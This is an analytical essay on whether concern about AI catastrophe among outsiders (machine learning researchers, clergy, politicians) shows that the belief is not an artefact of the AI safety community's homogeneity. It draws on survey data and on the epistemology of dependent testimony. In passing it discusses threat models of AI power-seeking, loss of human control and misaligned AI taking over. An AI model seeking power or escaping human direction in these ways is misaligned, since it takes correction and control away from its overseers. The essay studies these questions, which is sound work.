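# Does concern about AI catastrophe outside the AI safety community show that the belief is not a product of that community's homogeneity?

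## The homogeneity charge and the community it is aimed at

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction, permanent human disempowerment or harm on a comparable scale. The people who have worked on it longest belong to the AI safety community, a network of researchers, funders, forums and advocacy groups that grew out of two small movements, effective altruism and rationalism. Most of them are young, male, secular and technically trained. Critics argue that this homogeneity explains the belief better than the evidence does. Defenders answer that machine learning researchers, religious leaders, populist conservatives and members of the public in many countries now voice the same concern, and that such a varied group is unlikely to share one subculture's blind spot. The strength of that answer depends on what each group fears and how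 it came to fear it.

### Origins and make-up

The rationalist movement formed around the online forum LessWrong and the long essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 had co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its members wanted to reason better, and its leading figures came to see advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Effective altruism (EA), which emerged at Oxford around 2010, is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. The two groups mixed socially in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area, and rationalists argued that making AI safe was among the best uses of charitable money. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide readership. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, was founded the same year.

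Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies media coverage of technology, names three main funders of AI safety in *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, published by Freethink: the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of felonies. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The field is still small. By one count, about 400 people worked in it full time in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. Roughly 600 of the 1,100 worked on technical research, and the rest on policy, governance and advocacy. The count excludes academics who do similar work under another label.

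Of the 2,078 people who answered the 2024 survey of effective altruists, 69% were men and 75% were white. Their median age was 31, nearly 30% had attended a university ranked in the world's top 25, and 70% placed themselves on the political left and 4.5% on the right. The organisers did not ask about religion that year, but in the *EA Survey 2022*, 80% of respondents were atheist, agnostic or non-religious. LessWrong's users are more homogeneous, except in politics. Among the 279 who answered the forum's 2024 census, the mean age was 32, 92% were male at birth, 89% were atheist or agnostic, and 58% worked or studied in computing. Of the same group, 36% called themselves liberal, 28% libertarian and 5% conservative. For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals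 their designers intend. Most were under 30, 84% were male, about 55% leaned progressive, and four were conservatives.

All of these respondents volunteered, and nobody knows the community's true composition, so the exact percentages deserve little trust, but the general picture is consistent enough to rely on. The mix of people trying to enter the field may be shifting a little. MATS, a large training fellowship for AI safety researchers, reports in *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* that 67% of applicants to its summer 2026 round who gave a gender were men. Men made up 71% of the applicants whom mentors judged good enough to take.

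### What its leaders believe

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders of the field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half the answers lay between 14% and 50%, nine were 70% or more, and none was below 5%. The typical respondent saw a 50% chance that by 2033 AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

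Those two figures, 25% and 34%, are the benchmark for every other group, but the question behind them did not mention AI. Most respondents surely had AI in mind, though one attributed most of their probability to the indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. The answers also depended heavily on the term "disempowerment". One respondent put extinction itself below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely. Another would not count a future as disempowerment so long as human preferences still shaped it. A public poll about extinction alone therefore covers something narrower.

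The leaders also did not all fear the same thing. Of the 59, 43 wanted the field to put more effort into preventing takeovers by humans using AI, for instance to make an authoritarian state permanent. The group leaned slightly towards less effort on takeovers by misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers never intended, mainly because of those who expected powerful AI later. So a politician who warns of AI-enabled tyranny shares a good part of the community's worry but may not believe in loss of control, where humans can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems.

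Some people in the field objected that the survey's organisers had invited guests partly because they already shared a set of ideas, recommended memos by some of the most prominent people who held those ideas, and then polled the guests and reported a consensus. The organisers accepted that they had selected for concern about existential risk but doubted that the memos had much influence, since many guests had probably answered before reading them. The selection is harmless if the survey is used as a benchmark of what the core of the community thinks, but it is a serious defect if anyone offers the 25% as expert evidence of how large the danger is.

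### The charge

A critic can charge the community with homogeneity bias, meaning shared errors that persist because its members are so similar, without calling anyone foolish or dishonest. Suppose that a thousand or so people of similar age, training and temperament learn a subject from the same few writers. By arguing with each other, they will catch many of their individual mistakes. They are less likely to catch a mistake that came with the training, because everyone in a position to check it has had the same training. Averaging their estimates would not remove it either, since averaging cancels errors in different directions but keeps an error that everyone shares.

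The community's ideas do come from concentrated sources. In the 2024 LessWrong census, 41% of respondents had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's book-length run of essays on reasoning. Respondents most often discovered the forum (22%) through a Harry Potter novel that Yudkowsky wrote to teach the same ideas.

Selection adds to the effect of shared reading. People who find the argument for AI catastrophe gripping join the field, while those who are unmoved by it do something else. Those who joined early become senior, make grants and decide which questions are worth asking, and newcomers learn the questions along with the answers. When outsiders disagree, insiders are ready to say that the sceptics have not engaged with the arguments or are reasoning towards a comfortable conclusion. Forecasts about 2100 cannot yet be checked against events, so mistakes are hard to correct.

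One candidate for the shared mistake is applying a theoretical argument, known as instrumental convergence, to real systems. The argument is that an AI with almost any goal would seek power and resources, since these help with almost any goal. It assumes a system that pursues its goal single-mindedly, and some critics within effective altruism complain that colleagues apply the conclusion to real systems without showing that those systems behave that way. The critics may be wrong, but if they are right, a community that learned the argument early and together is badly placed to notice the mistake.

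There is some direct evidence that alignment researchers misjudge their own group. Berg and colleagues asked them what they believed and what they thought their colleagues believed. Most did not expect human-level AI within five years but predicted that their colleagues did. The researchers agreed with each other less than they assumed, which counts against the homogeneity charge. But the finding also gives the charge some support, because people who overestimate a consensus have a reason to keep their doubts to themselves.

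Weiss-Blatt makes the charge from outside the community, based on its history and funding. In Freethink, she writes that journalists who report warnings of doom should "situate their warnings within the networks that produce them". People inside the community make a milder criticism. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article published in Transformer in spring 2026, describes a 2024 set of interviews in which 17 prominent AI safety experts were asked what the community was getting wrong. Their main complaints were overly theoretical argument and "being too insular". Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and co-founded a training programme for people who make videos about AI safety, told the magazine that a field without people like him cannot design solutions that serve them, asking "how do you know how I feel?" Singh's complaint is about whose interests the field serves. It could be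 fair even if the community were exactly right about the probability of catastrophe, so it lends the charge of error less support than it may appear to.

A survey of readers of Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the rationalist writer Scott Alexander, also weakens the demographic part of the charge. These readers closely resemble the community. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* (2025) compared them with the American population and found that 88% were male, 77% were non-religious (against 27% of Americans) and 51% had a graduate or professional degree (against 14%). Most of them must have met the argument for AI catastrophe many times, yet only 43% were somewhat or extremely worried about existential risk from AI, and 35% were not very worried or not worried at all. Being a secular, highly educated man who reads rationalist blogs is evidently not enough to produce the belief. If the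 community has a shared bias, selection and common reading are more likely causes than sex or religion as such.

It is unclear whether the community's demographic skew would raise or lower its concern about AI. Transformer cites a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic in which women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. General concern about AI is very different from expecting extinction, but critics who assume that a more balanced community would worry less have not shown this.

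### The reply from convergence and the answer to it

Convergence is agreement on a claim by groups that differ in background, values and interests. If the belief came from the peculiarities of one subculture, most people without those peculiarities should not hold it. Frazier (2024), a law professor, gave an early version of this reply in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*. He pointed to members in many countries, to law professors and biologists alongside computer scientists, and to people inside AI companies who stood to lose money from strict regulation. He argued that this mixture protects the community from "being easily dismissed as an insular and exclusive bunch".

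Frazier's argument has a weakness that recurs in later versions. He defines membership by shared concern, so anyone who comes to agree counts as a member and adds to the diversity, while a biologist who heard the case and rejected it is not counted. Some of his examples also concern other claims. He mentions the philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose project at Yale deals with the ethics of AI broadly and whose doubts about AI need not concern human survival.

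The reply to the homogeneity charge has since shifted from citing variety within the community to citing agreement outside it. This is a better argument in principle, because a Southern Baptist pastor or a Republican populist has no allegiance to the community. But critics can answer that the community persuaded them. If the belief spread by diffusion, meaning that it passed from one group to others through argument, media, funding or organising, the new believers may simply have inherited the old mistake. Frazier's own essay gives some support to this answer. He notes that officials in the United States, Britain, the European Union and Japan have voiced "concerns that originated with the AI Safety community", and he credits EA chapters abroad with giving the movement its international base.

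The community's influence on outside concern is clearest among the leaders of AI companies, whose warnings seem reluctant because they are about their own products. In November 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that among the leadership of the five biggest AI developers at least four "have clearly been heavily influenced by ideas from LessWrong". Freethink reproduces the details. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, posted on the forum early on and credits Yudkowsky for his decision to work on general AI; Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI attended a rationalist workshop in 2015; Elon Musk took much from Bostrom's book. Habryka has an obvious interest in his forum's importance, and "influenced" is a loose word, but details this specific make it hard to treat those leaders' warnings as independent confirmation.

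A different background does not guarantee independence either. John Sherman, a television producer in Baltimore, told Transformer that he had known nothing about AI until he read an article Yudkowsky wrote for *TIME* in 2023. Sherman now runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction. He got the belief from the community's best-known writer, yet a defender might list him as evidence of convergence because he is non-technical and lives far from Silicon Valley. Senator Bernie Sanders met Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, in February 2026, but this is weaker evidence of the same process because the meeting does not show what Sanders already thought.

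The counter-reply can also go too far. People learn true things from those who found them out first, and a newcomer who was able to check the argument, and did, adds some support for it. Shared evidence, such as a new AI product or a widely reported incident, can also move several groups at once without any contact between them. Timing helps to tell these routes apart. Transformer reports that for years much of the community avoided courting the public, partly because it worried that publicity would start a race to build the systems it feared. Yudkowsky and Soares turned to mass outreach only recently. If a group voiced the concern before anyone from the community approached it, diffusion is hard to credit as the explanation, although the group could have got the idea from Bostrom's 2014 bestseller.

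### Origin, truth and popularity

Both sides tend to treat whether the belief is an artefact of the community, whether it is true, and whether many people hold it as the same question. Calling it an artefact means that people without the community's traits and reading would not have arrived at it. That is a claim about causes, and a belief with a disreputable cause can still be correct. Weiss-Blatt thinks the catastrophe scenarios have many flaws, and she may be right, but showing this requires examining the scenarios rather than listing donors.

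The opposite combination is also possible. Benj Edwards, a technology reporter at *Ars Technica*, told Weiss-Blatt that everyone has grown up on science fiction in which AI takes over the world. Suppose *The Terminator* had made both pastors and programmers afraid of AI. Their agreement would then show that the AI safety community had not produced the belief, but it would still be no reason to hold it.

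The popularity of a belief is weaker evidence than either side hopes. In the Seismic poll, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. People may rank a danger last because they have weighed it and think it unlikely, because it seems remote compared with losing a job, or because they have never heard the argument. Only the first reason would count against the community's judgement.

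The origin of the belief does bear on whether it is true, in one limited way. Someone who raised their own estimate of the danger because 59 specialists put it at around 25% was treating the specialists' belief as evidence. If that belief turned out to be a product of their community's homogeneity, that person should return to whatever estimate the arguments alone support, which might be low or high.

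## When agreement between unlike groups counts as evidence

A pastor's warning about AI counts against the homogeneity charge only if the pastor would be less likely to give it if the charge were true than if it were false. The likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival. An observation with a ratio of 1 does not change the odds, however striking it seems. Philosophers of science have studied when agreement between repeated experiments counts as evidence, and epistemologists have studied the same question for expert opinions.

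### Eliminating a rival explanation

Scientists trust a result more when several different methods produce it, and philosophers call such a result robust. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, asks how the methods must differ for this trust to make sense. His main case begins in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown saw grains of an unusually large pollen moving about in water. Brown wondered whether the form of that pollen was responsible, but other pollens moved too. To test whether a vital force in living matter was responsible, he tried powdered minerals, which also moved. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. By 1905, when Einstein's work on molecules explained the motion, few rival explanations remained.

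Most of those experiments were nearly identical. Replacing pollen with stone dust mattered because, if a vital force caused the motion, the dust should have stayed still. Schupbach generalises that a new source helps when the favoured hypothesis would strongly explain its agreement and a surviving rival would strongly explain its disagreement. Other differences between the sources hardly matter. He also works out that the favoured hypothesis gains more if the eliminated rival was plausible to begin with and had fitted the earlier results well, so eliminating a far-fetched rival adds almost no support.

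By this rule, whose agreement is the best evidence depends on the suspected cause of the belief. If critics blame the community's secularism, agreement from a Southern Baptist is good evidence against them. If they blame its reading list, a Baptist who has read Yudkowsky is no better evidence than a programmer who has, and a programmer who reached the same view without ever hearing of LessWrong is much better than either. Since selection and common reading are likelier causes than sex or religion, a group's past contact with the community matters more than how much it differs demographically.

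Stegenga and Menon argue in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that lines of evidence can rely on different materials, assumptions or theories without being probabilistically independent. A church and a trade union are very different organisations, but if both took their view from the same briefing, the second organisation's agreement adds little evidence.

### Followers and checkers

Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A novice who hears the guru and then a thousand followers has in effect heard one opinion. More generally, if X believes a claim and Y agrees, Y's agreement multiplies the odds on the claim by the probability that Y would agree with X if the claim were true, divided by the probability that Y would agree if it were false. A blind follower would agree in either case, so both probabilities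 are 1 and the odds do not change. The odds also do not change if Y follows X only 80% of the time, or 40%, provided that the percentage does not depend on whether X is right.

Y's agreement with X adds evidence only if Y could have caught X's mistakes. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may have reached the belief without relying on X at all, like a second eyewitness. Or Y may have heard X's reasons, thought of objections that X had missed, and found that they failed. The second way matters for AI because it means that the agreement of someone the AI safety community persuaded can still count as additional evidence.

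Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, denies that non-independent opinions are worthless in general. He argues that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples are unconvincing. But he accepts that Goldman is close to an important truth, which he finds in economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people decide one after another, and the later ones copy the earlier ones because so many earlier choices seem to outweigh their own information. Agreement among many people can then rest on what the first two or three knew. Coady still gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts.

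Jennifer Lackey objected from another direction in 2013. *Belief Dependence* (Barnett 2019) explains her argument with a story about a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, while Beth and Chad give the other, but Chad copied from Beth. Lackey thinks the value of Chad's answer depends on how he copied, though most people would call it worthless. If he checked Beth's answer, or first satisfied himself that she was good at logic, his agreement carries some weight even though it depends on hers. If he copied blindly, he was reasoning so badly that his opinion would have deserved little weight anyway. So she sees no need for a rule that discounts opinions just for being dependent.

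Barnett thinks some such rule is unavoidable. He imagines that millions of people tell the sex of chickens by watching them strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. If they all call a chicken male, the probability that it is male is 90%, the same as if only one of them had said so. Even if they have never met, their agreement adds nothing, because anyone who knew their method could have predicted it from the first answer. On Barnett's account, an opinion adds no weight if it is fully predictable from the others. Being unpredictable is not enough by itself, since Chad's opinion would also add nothing if he rolled a die to decide whether to copy Beth.

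The exam story also shows how much evidence a partial check adds. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, so the odds that her answer is right are 5 to 1. Chad copies her but has a 50% chance of noticing a mistake. He always agrees when she is right and agrees half the time when she is wrong, so his agreement doubles the odds to 10 to 1.

Goldman, Lackey and Barnett disagree less than it seems. All three give weight to a believer who checked the claim and none to one who would have agreed regardless, and much of their dispute is about whether to call the checker "dependent". Barnett's account is the most useful for AI because it also covers groups that had no contact with the community. Strangers who all apply the same rule of thumb, such as that the cleverer species always ends up in charge, resemble the chicken-sexers. Similarly, if a church had condemned every new technology for a century,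 its condemnation of AI would give outsiders no evidence about AI.

A shared source usually weakens the evidence from agreement without eliminating it. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, work through a case in which two friends predict a storm. The first prediction raises the probability from 50% to 68%. The second raises it to 82% if the friends relied on different weather reports and to 76% if they relied on the same one. The second prediction still helps when they share a report because it makes it more certain what the report said.

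### When a consensus reflects knowledge

Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that an outsider who cannot judge a claim may believe it because specialists agree on it only if shared knowledge is the best explanation of their agreement. Other possible explanations are luck, a common bias and a decision to present a united front. American geneticists chose to present a united front in 1956, in a report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe levels. One of their worries was that physicists would otherwise take over the subject.

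Miller gives three conditions, each of which a consensus can meet to varying degrees. First, the parties must understand the claim they agree on in the same way and accept the same standards of evidence. Second, several kinds of evidence must appear to support the same conclusion, with nobody ignoring or suppressing contrary evidence. Third, the parties must be socially diverse.

For agreement between groups to count as evidence, they need to mean the same thing by their terms. At the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, governments agreed on a document partly because it left terms such as "family planning" and "reproductive rights" open to interpretation, according to an analysis Miller cites. The term "existential threat" could help secure agreement on a statement about AI in the same way. Miller illustrates the need for diversity with a thought experiment in which epidemiologists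 and chemists all find passive smoking harmless, but tobacco companies turn out to have funded every study. Although the researchers used different methods, the industry's money explains their agreement better than knowledge does.

Even a diverse group can agree on something false, Miller thinks, because different biases can push in the same direction. Miller therefore finds the philosopher Aviezer Tucker too optimistic in arguing that a large, uncoerced group whose members share no interest or bias is unlikely to agree on something unless they know it. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical scientists agreed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers, when the cause was a bacterium. An eminent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from continuous antacids than they would have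 from a single course of antibiotics. Similarly, a preacher who sees AI as idolatry, a populist who distrusts large technology companies and a researcher who wants the field to seem important could all reach the same alarming conclusion.

Miller's conditions fit scientific communities better than they fit a mixture of voters, clergy and politicians, who share no standards of evidence. He accepts fellow philosopher Steve Fuller's view that when a random group of poll respondents happen to agree, each for their own reasons, their consensus is only accidental and cannot indicate knowledge. A poll can still be good evidence about who finds a belief credible, and the homogeneity charge is partly a claim about that.

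### Four explanations and four checks

There are four broad explanations for why unlike groups all warn that AI could end in catastrophe. One is that each group separately recognised a sound argument. A physicist and a bishop who have never heard of each other might both work out that people may be unable to stop a machine more capable than themselves. Their agreement would then count almost fully as independent evidence that the concern is justified.

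Diffusion is another. How much the agreement counts then depends on what the group did with the idea.

Alternatively, the groups may have responded to shared evidence or to a shared culture, such as science fiction. Either would count against the claim that the belief is a product of the community's homogeneity, but only the shared evidence would suggest that the danger is real. A real incident involving an AI system is some evidence of danger, but ten groups reacting to the same incident do not provide ten pieces of evidence.

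Finally, the groups may be using the same term for different fears. If one group means extinction, another means unemployment and a third means censorship, there is no agreement to explain.

From outside, these can be hard to tell apart. Pilditch and colleagues show that shared evidence, direct communication and a shared background can all produce the same pattern of agreement while having different effects on how much it is worth. Counting the groups therefore settles little without some history of how each came to its view. Four checks supply that history:

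1. **Is it the same claim?** A group that fears job losses or surveillance has not confirmed a belief about extinction or loss of control, even if it signed the same statement.
2. **By what route did the group reach it?** Members may have relied on their own work, a news story, a book, a briefing or a grant-funded campaign. The route shows whether they could have caught a mistake.
3. **Did the group hold the view before contact with the community?** If so, diffusion through that contact cannot explain it. Reading the community's books counts as contact.
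4. **Did someone pick the group because it agreed?** This concerns the person making the argument more than the group. A list of believers is uninformative without the number of comparable groups that heard the case and did not believe it.

### An illustrative calculation

This example uses illustrative probabilities, which nobody has measured, to show how much the checks matter. Let R be the hypothesis that the argument for catastrophic AI risk persuades people without the community's traits, and A the hypothesis that the belief is an artefact of the community. Suppose that R and A start at even odds, and that an outside group would voice concern with probability 0.6 if R is true and 0.2 if A is true. Each independent group that voices concern then multiplies the odds on R by the likelihood ratio, 0.6/0.2 = 3. Four such groups raise the odds to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 to 1.

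Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the groups' concerns are independent of one another, both given R and given A. If one of the four groups simply follows another, its ratio is 1 and the total drops to 27.

Outreach weakens the evidence more. Suppose the community has campaigned among these groups, so that each would voice concern with probability 0.5 even if the belief were an artefact. The likelihood ratio for each group then falls to 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and all four together give only about 2.1 to 1.

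Selection can reverse the result. Suppose somebody picked the four from a list of twelve and the other eight stayed silent. With the original figures, silence has probability 0.4 under R and 0.8 under A, so each silent group halves the odds on R. Eight silent groups divide the odds of 81 by 256, which leaves about 0.3, or roughly 3 to 1 in favour of A.

| Illustrative case | Ratio for each group | Odds, R to A | Probability of R |
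|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent groups voice concern | 3 | 81 to 1 | 99% |
| One of the four merely follows another | 3 for three groups, 1 for the follower | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| Outreach raises the figure under A to 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 to 1 | 67% |
| Four of twelve voice concern, eight stay silent | 3 for each that speaks, 0.5 for each that is silent | 0.3 to 1 | 24% |

The last result is sensitive to how groups are counted. If five of the twelve had spoken, the odds would have favoured R by 1.9 to 1, so the conclusion could depend on whether an analyst counts Catholics and evangelicals as one group or two. Silence also counts as evidence only if the group had heard the argument, since a group that hadn't would probably have been silent under either hypothesis.

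Outreach should also raise the figure under R, because if the argument really does persuade outsiders, a campaign should make them more likely to voice concern. Suppose that once a group has heard the case properly, the probability that it voices concern is 0.9 under R and 0.5 under A. Each group that voices concern then multiplies the odds of R over A by 1.8, and each group that does not divides them by 5. Two unconvinced groups would more than cancel four concerned ones. Groups that heard the argument and were unmoved may therefore be more informative than the groups that defenders usually cite.

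There are other possibilities besides R and A, and Schupbach's derivation includes a catch-all hypothesis for explanations nobody has listed. If science fiction had frightened all four groups, the evidence against A could be strong without supporting R over the science-fiction explanation.

Better data would only partly solve the problem of choosing the numbers. Pilditch and colleagues show that the usual tools for calculating with probabilities work well for a few sources with known connections but fail when the sources also talk to one another. Suppose the two friends who predicted the storm tell a third, Danny, and only Danny's forecast reaches the listener. The value of his forecast should depend on whether the two friends used the same weather report. The model cannot calculate that adjustment, so someone has to estimate it. Anyone who assigns 0.5 to a group after a campaign is making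 the same kind of estimate, so the direction of each correction is more certain than its size.

### Why diffusion is not disproof

In the example, outreach weakened the evidence from each group but did not turn it into evidence for A, since 1.2 is still more than 1. People often learn true things from others, as most did with the germ theory of disease, so how much their agreement counts depends on whether they were able and free to reject the claim.

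People are able to reject a claim if they understand the argument well enough to notice a flaw and have heard the best replies, and they are free to reject it if they have little to lose. Soviet biologists risked the Gulag if they refused to support Lysenko's theories, so their consensus was worthless as evidence. Money can have a less obvious influence. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Funding from drug companies or AI safety grants makes agreement easier to predict and therefore less informative, but it does not show that the company-sponsored studies were wrong or that grant recipients are insincere.

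Outsiders can see some signs that a group has really checked a claim. The group may accept part of the claim and reject the rest, answer objections that the community had not considered, or hold to the view against its own interests. The clearest sign is that some people who heard the same case rejected it. Barnett points out that a student who double-checks every copied answer but never changes one adds no evidence if outsiders know this in advance. An outreach programme that persuaded everyone would be suspect for the same reason. Critics and defenders therefore both need to know how many people rejected the case.

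### What defeating the artefact hypothesis would leave open

R is a claim about persuasion, and unsound arguments can persuade very different kinds of people. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a sound argument of this type would persuade a wide range of groups with probability 0.8, and an unsound but frightening one with probability 0.5. Then even certainty that R is true would multiply the odds that the argument is sound by only 1.6. The 81-to-1 result against the artefact hypothesis therefore can't be applied to the question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

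Even if the belief is a product of the community's homogeneity, that would not show that the risk is unreal. As Miller stresses, a consensus that fails his conditions merely gives outsiders no further reason to believe the claim.

People who are very unlike the AI safety community offer the best test of whether its traits produced the belief, but many of them could not find a technical error in the argument. Machine learning researchers are better placed to find such an error, but they share much of the training that may have led the community to miss it.

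## Machine learning researchers in large surveys

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research group based in Berkeley, surveyed machine learning researchers about the future of their field. Its Expert Survey on Progress in AI has an advantage over most evidence of convergence because the organisers chose whom to ask by where they had published, regardless of their beliefs. The survey included researchers who thought the danger negligible as well as those who thought it likely, whereas an open letter leaves out everyone who declined to sign it.

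The 2024 results have been slow to appear. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025 that they were "coming soon". In March 2026 the creator of a Manifold betting market on the outcome, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), extended its deadline to wait for them. In November 2026 Kauk put the survey's main question to 241 language models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, and still compared their answers with those researchers gave in 2023. The best available figures therefore show what researchers thought in October 2023, before three years of rapid progress in AI.

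### The 2023 survey

Grace's team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them and offered each person $50 to take the survey. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. In the invitation, the team described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk.

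Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked about catastrophe in four ways. They first asked all respondents to suppose that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later in the survey, each respondent also saw one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, that asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

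| Wording | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |

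The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. On the general question, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and one in ten gave at least 25%. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance of something like extinction. The journal version of the paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025), concludes that concern about existential risk is "widely held within the AI research community".

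Two of the results are inconsistent, which is a reason to be cautious about the exact numbers. Respondents who were asked how likely extinction or disempowerment was from losing control of AI gave a median of 10%, while those asked about AI causing either outcome in any way gave 5%. The first can't be more probable than the second, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause these outcomes. The same inconsistency appeared in 2022. Naming a cause probably makes a disaster easier to picture, so people think it more likely.

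The team asked researchers how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. False information such as deepfakes ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion came next at 79%, followed by authoritarian rulers controlling their populations and dangerous groups making tools such as engineered viruses, both at 73%. Worsening inequality was fifth. None of the five involves loss of control, though two resemble a worry of the AI safety community's leaders, that people could use AI to seize or entrench power.

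The researchers were also doubtful about a central step in the community's reasoning. The survey listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems would have each in 2043. Respondents rated ten of the traits at even odds or better. For example, 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. The exception was taking actions to attain power, which is the conclusion of the argument from instrumental convergence. Critics suspect that the community absorbed this argument too early and too uniformly. Yet a much larger group of technical people rated its conclusion the least likely of the eleven traits and still gave catastrophe a median probability of 5% or 10%. They may have had other routes to catastrophe in mind, or they may have thought that a less-than-even chance of power-seeking was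 enough to justify concern.

### Respondents outside the community

Grace's team did not ask people where they had first met the idea that AI could end in catastrophe, so we can't tell how the researchers reached their answers. The closest question was about how much thought they had given to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", which the survey explained as having a particular interest in the subject. Nearly all members of the AI safety community would have chosen it.

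This makes it unlikely that members of the community produced the result by answering in large numbers. Even if all of the 10.3% belonged to the community and gave at least 5% on the general question, 53% of the remaining respondents would still be at 5% or above, so the median without those members would not fall below 5%.

Respondents at the other end of the scale had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. These respondents have probably not read the Sequences or attended a rationalist workshop, so their answers are fairly good evidence that someone can regard AI catastrophe as a real possibility without having read the community's writing.

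But the same respondents' answers are weak evidence about whether the danger is real. By their own account they had not examined the argument, so they could hardly have caught a mistake in it. Their 5% may reflect a general impression picked up from colleagues, news reports or films. Respondents who had thought about the subject a lot or a great deal were better placed to check the argument, and they gave a median of 9%, but they are also the most likely to have learned it from the community. Grace and her colleagues also point out that worrying about a subject may cause people to think about it, as well as the reverse.

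Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who took it in North America or Europe. If the belief had spread from a community rooted in Britain and the United States, it should, if anything, be weaker among people educated in Asia. This evidence is limited, though. Many of these researchers have presumably worked in the West since, and on the general question about long-run outcomes the Asian and North American medians were both 5%. Researchers educated in Asia also expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than the others did, which could explain some of their extra concern.

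The survey is less informative about sex, because only around one in ten of the researchers was a woman. The women who answered generally expected less extreme outcomes than the men, both good and bad. The Seismic poll, however, found women more worried about AI than men, so it is unclear whether a community with more women would be more alarmed. Machine learning researchers are also as male and as technically trained as the people critics complain about. Their agreement can be evidence against attributing the belief to effective altruism or rationalist reading, but it is little evidence against attributing it to the outlook of male engineers.

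### A flat median while outreach grew

Machine learning researchers' median probability of an extremely bad outcome from AI was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2016 hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts, and few people outside specialist circles discussed extinction from AI. By October 2023 ChatGPT had been public for almost a year, two open letters about AI risk had made headlines around the world, and governments had begun to hold hearings. If the AI safety community had talked researchers into their concern, the median should have risen as its outreach grew.

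Other measures did not rise much either. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean answer to the general question fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The mean answer to the broadest direct question hardly changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%, although only 149 people answered it in 2022. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues, up from two in 2022, but researchers from the original two conferences gave answers similar to those of the other respondents.

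These figures make it unlikely that the campaigns of 2023 created the researchers' concern, but they don't rule out an earlier influence. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out two years before the first survey, so the book and its publicity could have spread the idea among researchers by 2016. A series that began in 2010 would have been far more useful because it would have recorded researchers' views before the book.

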